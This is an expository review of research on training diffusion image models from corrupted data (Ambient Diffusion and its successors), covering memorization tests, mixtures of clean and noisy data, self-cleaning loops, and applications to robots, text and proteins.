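### Very small datasets and missing pixels

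Daras and colleagues report that the ambient loss did not work in preliminary experiments with fewer than 100 samples. The method also does not solve the original problem of *Ambient Diffusion*, since it gives no exact way to learn from images with missing pixels or other linear damage such as blur. Its derivation assumes Gaussian noise.

*DiffEM* (Hosseintabar, Chen and colleagues, October 2025), whose five authors include Daras and Daskalakis, addresses that problem with expectation maximization, a classic method for learning from incomplete data that alternates between two steps. First, a diffusion model that takes a damaged image as input generates a plausible clean version of every image in the dataset. The trainer then applies the known type of damage to these reconstructions and trains the model to undo it. After about twenty rounds, an ordinary diffusion model learns from the last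 set of reconstructions.

The researchers prove that, apart from training error, each round brings the reconstructions closer to explaining the damaged data. To show that the reconstructions approach the true clean distribution, they also need to assume identifiability, which means that different clean distributions produce measurably different damaged data. With 75% of pixels missing on CIFAR-10, DiffEM had a better FID than EM-MMPS, the best earlier method of this type (10.24 against 13.18). The 2023 Ambient Diffusion model scored 28.88 with only 60% missing. On CelebA with 75% missing, DiffEM again had the better FID (10.75 against 61.40), but EM-MMPS did better on a similar distance computed from DINOv2 features (322 against 424). Hosseintabar and colleagues give memorization as a reason to train on damaged data, but did not test for it.

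### Restoring images that SDXL may have memorized

Daras and colleagues looked for memorization in SDXL as released before turning to their own models. They took 10,000 random images from LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, damaged them severely, and had SDXL restore them.

In one version of the attack, the researchers used an object detector to find whole faces or large objects, masked them, and had SDXL's inpainting model fill the gaps using the original captions. Some results matched the originals almost pixel for pixel. This version did not seem to work without captions. In the other version, the researchers added heavy noise to the latents and gave no caption. The model's one-step estimate was a blur, but full generation from the same noisy latent sometimes produced an image very close to the original.

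SDXL's developers have not disclosed its training set, so nobody can look up whether these images were in it, and the evidence has to come from the restorations. The background of a photograph doesn't determine a face that has been cut out of it, and a model that had learned only what faces generally look like would fill in a different plausible face each time. If the model restores the right face, with the right expression and lighting, it was most likely trained on that picture or a duplicate.

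This evidence is persuasive for the pixel-perfect cases but weaker for the looser matches. A caption may name a celebrity whose face the model learned from other photographs, and a noisy latent still contains some of the picture. The study has no control group of images that could not have been in SDXL's training data, such as photographs taken after its release, to show how closely the model can restore an image it has not memorized.

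The researchers also compared their noise attack with the older test by Somepalli and colleagues, which gives the model only a prompt. A much larger share of the restored images had a DINOv2 similarity above 0.95 to a LAION image. They conclude that diffusion models memorize more than previous work had found, but acknowledge that their attack starts with more information. The attack measures what someone who already has a damaged copy of an image can recover, which is a different risk from a model reproducing the image without being given a copy.

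### Does noisy training reduce copying?

The paper's evidence that its method helps comes from a separate comparison of two fine-tuned models, one trained on clean FFHQ faces and one on faces with noise at t_n = 500. Daras and colleagues added heavier noise (t = 900) to the training faces, had both models restore them, and measured the DINOv2 similarity of each result to its nearest training face. The whole distribution of similarities was lower for the model trained on noisy faces.

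This improves in one respect on the memorization test in *Ambient Diffusion*, where image quality fell along with similarity. With the consistency loss, the FID at t_n = 500 is close to the clean baseline, so blur is a less likely explanation. However, the researchers do not specify whether the model in this comparison had the consistency loss, and without it the faces are blurrier. They also restored only training faces, so a model that is better at restoring any face would score higher even if it remembered none of them. Testing on unseen faces too would have distinguished memorization from general restoration ability.

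Even taken at face value, a shift in similarity describes only typical outputs. If 9,990 of 10,000 restorations became less similar to the training data and ten remained perfect copies, the distribution would shift just as clearly, but the people in those ten pictures would be no better protected. A privacy guarantee such as differential privacy has to cover them too, and Daras and colleagues do not prove such a guarantee.

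Shah, Kalavasis and colleagues (2025), in *Does Generation Require Memorization?*, measured the downside of noisy training more directly. Daskalakis is not one of the paper's four authors, but his collaborator Daras is, so the test is not fully independent. On a finite dataset, a model that perfectly minimizes the ordinary training loss generates only copies of the training images, so any originality comes from imperfect training. They prove that a perfect minimizer of the ambient loss likewise leads the sampler to the noisy training images when the sampler reaches noise level σ_n. The noisy images reveal less about the originals, because one noisy copy does not determine the clean image, and they are harder to memorize, because noise cannot be compressed.

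They analyze when memorization is useful. If a dataset contains a single picture of some rare kind of thing, a model that doesn't fit that picture may get the whole kind wrong. Under heavy noise, rare kinds blend into common ones, and the model loses little by not fitting the picture closely. They conclude that memorization is needed only at low noise levels, which supply fine detail. Their method therefore uses the ambient loss on noisy copies at high noise levels and ordinary training on the clean images at low ones. They make one noisy copy of each image and reuse it throughout training, because a model given fresh noise on every pass could average the noise away.

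On FFHQ they trained models from scratch and counted the generated faces with a similarity above 0.9, which they treat as exact copies on this dataset. Each entry gives the FID, with the share of copies in brackets:

| Training faces | Ordinary training | Deleted pixels (2023 method) | Noisy images only (2024 method) | Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 16.21 (47.9%) | 23.40 (30.3%) | 27.92 (10.6%) | 15.05 (29.9%) |
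| 1,000 | 12.26 (33.9%) | 15.73 (10.1%) | 25.57 (6.5%) | 11.30 (7.5%) |
| 3,000 | 6.42 (0.46%) | 7.44 (0.43%) | 16.28 (0.36%) | 6.46 (0.42%) |

Training on noisy images alone reduces copying more than any other method here, but it greatly lowers image quality. With 3,000 faces, the loss in quality outweighs the benefit, because copies are already rare and removing a few more raises FID from 6.4 to 16.3. The combined method of Shah and colleagues preserves quality, but its benefit also shrinks as the dataset grows, and they state that it offers no privacy guarantees.

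It also did little to reduce memorization in a model that generates images from text. When they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 10,000 captioned images, the average similarity to the nearest training image fell only from 0.378 to 0.373. In such models, a prompt alone can trigger a particular training image, and adding noise to the images does not prevent this. Combining their method with one that targets the prompts lowered the similarity to 0.192, compared with 0.208 for the prompt method alone.

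An outside group has tested the 2023 pixel-deletion method, though not the 2024 loss. In *Redistribute Ensemble Training for Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Guan, Wu and colleagues (2025) generated 65,536 images from each of several CIFAR-10 models and counted those unusually close, pixel by pixel, to a training image. By their strictest threshold, ordinary training produced 111 near-copies and Ambient Diffusion produced 22, while FID worsened from 8.81 to 11.7. Their own method, which skips training images that the model already fits unusually well, produced 10 without loss of quality. They also tried ordinary training on images with added noise, without an ambient loss. That model produced 197 near-copies, more than the model trained on clean images, and had an FID of 94.61.

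## Combining a little good data with a lot of bad data

A few clean images could supply the fine detail that noisy ones lack. *How much is a noisy image worth?*, by Daras, Yeshwanth Cherapanamjeri and Daskalakis, measures how many are needed. The researchers trained more than 80 models from scratch on CIFAR-10, CelebA-HQ and ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Training from scratch removes the doubt about the SDXL experiments, where the model had already been trained on clean images of faces.

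### Clean images for detail, noisy images for structure

The algorithm requires the noise level of each training image, which is zero for a clean image and σ_n for a noisy one. The trainer adds any amount of noise to a clean image and applies the ordinary loss. For a noisy image, the trainer adds enough noise to bring the total above σ_n and applies the ambient loss. All images therefore train the model at noise levels above σ_n, but only the clean ones train it at levels below σ_n. The consistency loss is no longer necessary, so training takes no more compute than usual.

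This division of labour works because Gaussian noise hides texture before it hides large shapes. A noisy photograph of a dog still shows where the dog is, though not its fur. The researchers add that FID, like human viewers, is more sensitive to errors in structure than in texture. The scores below may therefore flatter a model whose textures are slightly wrong. The noisy images have σ_n = 0.2:

| Training data | CIFAR-10 | CelebA-HQ | ImageNet |
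|---|---|---|---|
| All clean | 1.99 | 2.40 | 1.41 |
| All noisy, with consistency loss | 11.93 | 12.97 | 5.32 |
| 10% clean and nothing else | 17.30 | 11.92 | 10.57 |
| 10% clean, 90% noisy | 2.81 | 2.75 | 1.68 |

On ImageNet, neither the noisy images nor the small clean set gives a good model alone, but training on both gives a model nearly as good as one trained on a fully clean dataset. Even fewer clean images help a lot. On CIFAR-10, training on 1% clean and 99% noisy images gave an FID of 3.53. With 10% clean images and twice the noise (σ_n = 0.4), the FID was 3.56.

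The consistency loss also had limits in the runs on noisy images alone. At σ_n = 0.05 on CIFAR-10, it lowered the FID from 4.53 (the score when generation stops at σ_n) to 2.82. At σ_n = 0.2, it made almost no difference (12.12 against 11.93).

### A simple model of the two kinds of learning

To explain these results, the researchers analyze a much simpler problem. The clean data consists of only k points in a space of d dimensions, and each observation is one of these points plus Gaussian noise with its own standard deviation σ_i, which is at least 1. The best observations, with σ_i = 1, play the part of clean images. The task is to recover the points and how often each occurs. Given enough samples, and leaving out constants and the terms for the confidence level, the error is at most

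k·(d / Σ 1/σ_i⁴)^(1/4) + k³·(k log k / Σ 1/σ_i^(4k−2))^(1/(4k−2)).

The error here is the average distance that probability has to move to turn the estimate into the truth.

The first term is the error in finding the subspace that contains the k points, which has at most k dimensions however large d is. This step can use second moments (averages of products of two coordinates), whose variance grows like σ⁴, so a noisy sample counts for 1/σ⁴ of a sample with σ = 1. The second term is the error in locating the points within the subspace. On a line, there are 2k − 1 unknowns (k positions and k − 1 free frequencies), and the estimator computes them from the averages of x, x², ..., x^(2k−1). Raising a noisy number to the power 2k − 1 also raises its noise to that power, so the variance grows like σ^(4k−2) and a noisy sample counts for 1/σ^(4k−2) of a sample with σ = 1.

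With three points and σ = 2, a noisy sample is worth 1/16 of a clean one for finding the subspace, but only 1/1024 for telling the points apart. A matching lower bound shows that no estimator can avoid this sharp reduction. The dimension d appears only in the first term, so with enough noisy samples to find the subspace, the number of clean samples needed stops growing with d. Photographs are not mixtures of a few points, and the researchers advise caution in applying the result to real data.

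### The price of a noisy image

The researchers estimate how many noisy images it takes to replace a clean one by comparing datasets. Let a clean image be worth 1 and a noisy one c, and assume that the dataset with the better (lower) FID is worth at least as much. On ImageNet, 70% of the clean images (FID 1.65) did slightly better than 10% clean plus 90% noisy (1.68). So 0.7 ≥ 0.1 + 0.9c, which means c is at most 2/3 and it takes at least 1.5 noisy images to replace a clean one. But 30% clean plus 70% noisy (1.59) did better than 70% clean, so 0.3 + 0.7c ≥ 0.7, which means c is at least 4/7 and it takes at most 1.75 noisy images.

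The researchers give this range of 1.5 to 1.75 for all three datasets, but their CIFAR-10 scores don't fit it. Training on half of the clean images (FID 2.40) clearly did better than training on 10% clean and 90% noisy images (FID 2.81). If a noisy image is worth a fraction c of a clean one, then 0.5 ≥ 0.1 + 0.9c, so a clean image is worth at least 2.25 noisy ones. The ImageNet range is also less certain than it looks, since its lower end depends on an FID difference of 0.03.

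So few noisy images can replace a clean one only when some clean data is present, and the researchers leave out all mixtures with less than 10% clean data. Once the clean images have taught the model fine detail, another noisy image can still help with structure, where it is worth only slightly less than a clean one. Without any clean images, the noisy ones have to supply the detail too, and they are worth much less. On ImageNet, training on 30% of the clean images alone scored 4.34, while training on the entire noisy dataset scored 5.32 (lower is better), so it takes more than 3.3 noisy images to replace each clean one. The simple model suggests that this ratio could be far higher.

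Lu, Yu and Lo (2025), an independent group at the University of Waterloo, also report in *SFBD-OMNI* that as few as 50 clean samples make it substantially easier to recover the clean distribution from noisy data. Clean samples also help where recovery from corrupted data alone is impossible in principle. For example, grey photographs of faces do not determine the distribution of skin and hair colours, but a few colour photographs can show which of the possible distributions is right.

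### Damage of an unknown kind

Most bad images on the web are blurred, heavily compressed or badly lit in ways nobody has recorded, rather than corrupted by Gaussian noise of a known strength. Developers usually filter them out, which also removes whatever useful variety they contain. In *Ambient Diffusion Omni* (2025), Daras, Klivans, Daskalakis and two colleagues keep these images by adding enough Gaussian noise to hide the damage. Each one then looks like a good image with the same amount of noise, which the previous algorithm can handle.

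Theorem 4.2 of the paper shows why noise makes good and bad images alike. It uses total variation distance (TV), the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. TV is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. If all images from the distributions P and Q lie within a distance D of each other, then after adding noise of standard deviation σ,

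TV(noisy P, noisy Q) ≤ TV(P, Q) · D/(2σ).

The proof pairs images from P with images from Q so that the two coincide as often as possible. They differ with probability TV(P, Q), and when they do, they are at most D apart. Two Gaussians with centres D apart have a TV of at most D/(2σ), so if the noise is paired in the same way, the noisy versions of two different images differ with at most that probability. Multiplying the two probabilities gives the bound. For example, if P always gives 0 and Q always gives 1, their TV is 1, but adding noise with σ = 2 reduces it to at most 1/4.

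For real images, the theorem correctly implies that adding noise brings the distributions closer, but its threshold is too high to be useful. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and if each lies between −1 and 1, D is about 111. The bound then guarantees nothing until σ exceeds 55, far more noise than the method needs in practice. Blurred images become hard to distinguish from sharp ones at much lower noise levels because they differ only in fine detail, which noise hides first. In *Ambient Diffusion Policy*, Wei, Pfaff and colleagues (2026) later proved a better bound for Gaussian data whose energy is concentrated in coarse features, as it is in photographs. If two such distributions agree on the coarse features, the distance between them shrinks like 1/σ², however far apart they were at first.

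Daras and colleagues use a classifier to find the threshold. They add noise to good and bad images and train a network, which also receives the noise level, to estimate the probability that an image is a good one. At low noise, a blurred image is easy to identify, so the estimate is near 0. As the noise increases, it hides the blur and the estimate moves towards 0.5. An image's minimum noise level is the lowest one at which the average estimate passes a limit just below 0.5, such as 0.45. For one set of slightly blurred images, this happens at σ = 1.64. Daras and colleagues add that much noise to the image, then use it to train the diffusion model only at higher noise levels.

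Daras and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by blurring 90% of the images and leaving 10% clean. The blur strength is the standard deviation of the blurring filter, and the scores are FIDs:

| Blur strength | Clean 10% only | All images treated as clean | Ambient Diffusion Omni |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 8.79 | 2.47 | 2.44 |
| 0.6 | 8.79 | 11.42 | 5.34 |
| 0.8 | 8.79 | 28.26 | 6.00 |
| 1.0 | 8.79 | 45.32 | 6.16 |

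With the lightest blur, treating every image as clean works as well as the noise-dependent method. With stronger blur, treating them all as clean ruins the model, but the noise-dependent method still does better than discarding the blurred images. These results somewhat favor the noise-dependent method, because its classifier was trained on a balanced set of good and bad images. When the classifier was trained only on the diffusion model's own unbalanced dataset, the FID at a blur of 0.6 rose from 5.34 to 6.04.

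The method suits blur and JPEG compression, which mostly destroy fine detail. Colour shifts, low contrast, fog and missing regions change coarse features, which survive until the noise is very strong. Such images can require so much noise that the method amounts to discarding them. Missing pixels, the problem that started this line of research in 2023, are therefore among the hardest cases.

### Learning about dogs from cats

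At low noise levels, the new method still has only the good images to train on. Daras and colleagues add data there by using a second property of photographs, which is that when the noise is light, the best guess for a pixel depends almost entirely on the pixels near it. They checked this by giving a trained denoiser larger and larger pieces of an image and measuring its error at the centre. At low noise, the error almost stopped falling well before the pieces were as large as the whole image.

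A picture of something else can therefore help train a model to remove low levels of noise, if its small crops look like crops of the target images. The researchers use a second classifier, which is given only crops, to find the largest crop size at which it can't reliably distinguish the two sources. This size determines the maximum noise level at which the picture can be used this way. An image may be useful at high noise, where the whole picture is unrecognizable, and at low noise, where only small crops matter, but not in between. The researchers call this gap the "donut paradox".

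They demonstrated the idea with the AFHQ animal faces, using 10% of the dog pictures, or about 520 images. Training on these alone gave an FID of 12.08. Adding cat pictures at the noise levels chosen by the classifier lowered it to 8.92, since many patches of cat fur could just as well belong to a dog. With one fixed noise limit for all cats, the best result was 9.85, and setting the limit too low or too high lost most of the gain. Even computer-generated abstract patterns helped a little, giving an FID of 10.98. Adding dog pictures when generating cats helped much less, lowering the FID only from 5.20 to 5.11.

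### Results on real datasets

ImageNet has no quality labels, so Daras and colleagues ranked its images by CLIP-IQA, an automatic quality score, and treated the top 10% as good and the rest as bad. They compared their models with EDM2, a leading image generator at the time, at a resolution of 512 × 512. The table gives the FIDs of the largest models, measured against the training images and against separate test images. Guidance is a sampling technique that pushes each image more strongly towards the requested class.

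| Model | Training images | Training images, with guidance | Test images | Test images, with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDM2 | 1.91 | 1.81 | 2.88 | 2.73 |
| Ambient Diffusion Omni | 1.99 | 1.87 | 2.81 | 2.68 |
| Ambient Diffusion Omni with crops | 1.91 | 1.80 | 2.78 | 2.53 |

When generated images are compared with the training images, the best new model ties with EDM2 without guidance and leads by 0.01 with guidance, a difference too small to be meaningful. Without crops, the new method is slightly worse than EDM2 on this measure. The clearest gain is the 7% improvement on test images with guidance. The researchers also report that the average CLIP-IQA score of the generated images rose slightly, from 0.69 to 0.71, but they used the same score to select the good training images.

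The researchers explain the better test results by saying that their method "memorizes significantly less" because of the added noise. They infer this from FID. A model that copies its training data should have a better FID against training images than against test images, and this gap is smaller for the new model (0.73 versus 0.92, with guidance). But other kinds of overfitting also widen the gap, and the researchers did not count near-copies, which Shah and colleagues did for faces.

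A more practical experiment used MicroDiffusion, an inexpensive open text-to-image model that trains on four datasets. One of these, DiffusionDB, supplies 28% of the images, all made by older image generators. Daras and colleagues used the DiffusionDB images only at noise levels above σ = 2, a value they picked by hand and did not tune. The FID on COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs, improved from 12.37 to 10.61.

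A common alternative is to train on everything and then fine-tune on the best images. That gave a better FID of 10.27, but the pictures for a given prompt were more alike, scoring 3.22 on a measure of diversity compared with 3.65 for the new model. The main reason to keep bad data in this experiment is therefore that it gives more varied pictures.

### Using the model to clean its own data

Once a model has learned from bad images, it can also improve them. *Ambient Dataloops* (Rodriguez-Munoz, Daspit and colleagues, including Daskalakis, 2026) starts with a trained Ambient Diffusion Omni model and its noisy dataset. The model reduces the noise in each bad image, for example from σ = 2 to σ = 1, by generating a plausible version at the lower level. The method then labels the result as an image with noise of σ = 1 and continues training with the ambient loss, so the image can now contribute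 at more noise levels. The improved model can then clean the original dataset further in another loop.

On CIFAR-10 with a blur of 0.6, one loop lowered the FID from 5.69 to 4.95. For the text-to-image model, cleaning the DiffusionDB images from σ = 2 to σ = 1 lowered the COCO FID from 10.61 to 10.06, while scores for how well pictures match their prompts stayed the same overall. One table in the paper gives the COCO FID as 8.83, but that is the model's score on a different measure. The researchers also trained a model on protein structures predicted by AlphaFold. One loop made the generated structures 14.3% more diverse, while the share for which a suitable amino-acid sequence seems to exist fell by 0.2%. Nobody has yet made these proteins in a laboratory.

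Processing a dataset cannot add information about the world, a fact known as the data processing inequality. Rodriguez-Munoz and colleagues accept this, but argue that the first round of training may fail to extract all the information in the data, because the optimization can get stuck, and that partly cleaned images make the same information easier to learn. Their results fit this explanation. They trained all the models until performance stopped improving, so extra training time alone is unlikely to account for the gain. Their theory also requires the first model to be fairly accurate, because otherwise its errors can outweigh the benefit of cleaning.

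The other objection is that models often get worse when they train on their own output, as several earlier studies found. To avoid this, the researchers clean each image only partly, keep treating it as noisy, and stop after a few loops. Their tests show that this caution is necessary. When they cut the noise level by a factor of four in each loop, the FID fell from 5.67 to 5.14, 4.77 and 4.56, then rose to 5.08 in the fourth loop. When they removed all the noise every time, the FID was 4.99 after two loops but 8.93 after four.

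Choosing when to stop is harder in practice, because the researchers measured these scores against the complete undamaged CIFAR-10 dataset, which someone with mostly bad data would not have. Their way of predicting the best cleaning rate after the first loop uses the same undamaged images. The extra rounds also take a lot of computing power, and Rodriguez-Munoz and colleagues recommend the method only where data is scarcer than computing power.

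### Robots and text

In robotics, Wei and colleagues, including Daskalakis and Daras, used flawed demonstrations only at high and low noise levels when training a robot. The robot built block towers up to 33% taller than one trained on such demonstrations at every noise level.

Text behaves differently because diffusion models for text usually hide words instead of adding Gaussian noise, and the remaining words can reveal the subject even when most are hidden. Kleutgens and colleagues showed this with a model trained mostly on computer science abstracts, with some from mathematics. About four visible words typical of mathematics were enough to make it complete the text as mathematics. Heavy masking therefore doesn't make the two subjects alike, so training on off-topic text at high noise teaches the model to write about the wrong subject.

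Off-topic text can still help at low noise, when the visible words already establish the topic and the model mainly has to get grammar and spelling right. Kleutgens and colleagues used the same approach for a protein family with only 197 examples, adding unrelated proteins below a cutoff noise level. Of the sequences generated this way, 63% were new, belonged to the family and should fold properly, compared with 36% after ordinary fine-tuning.
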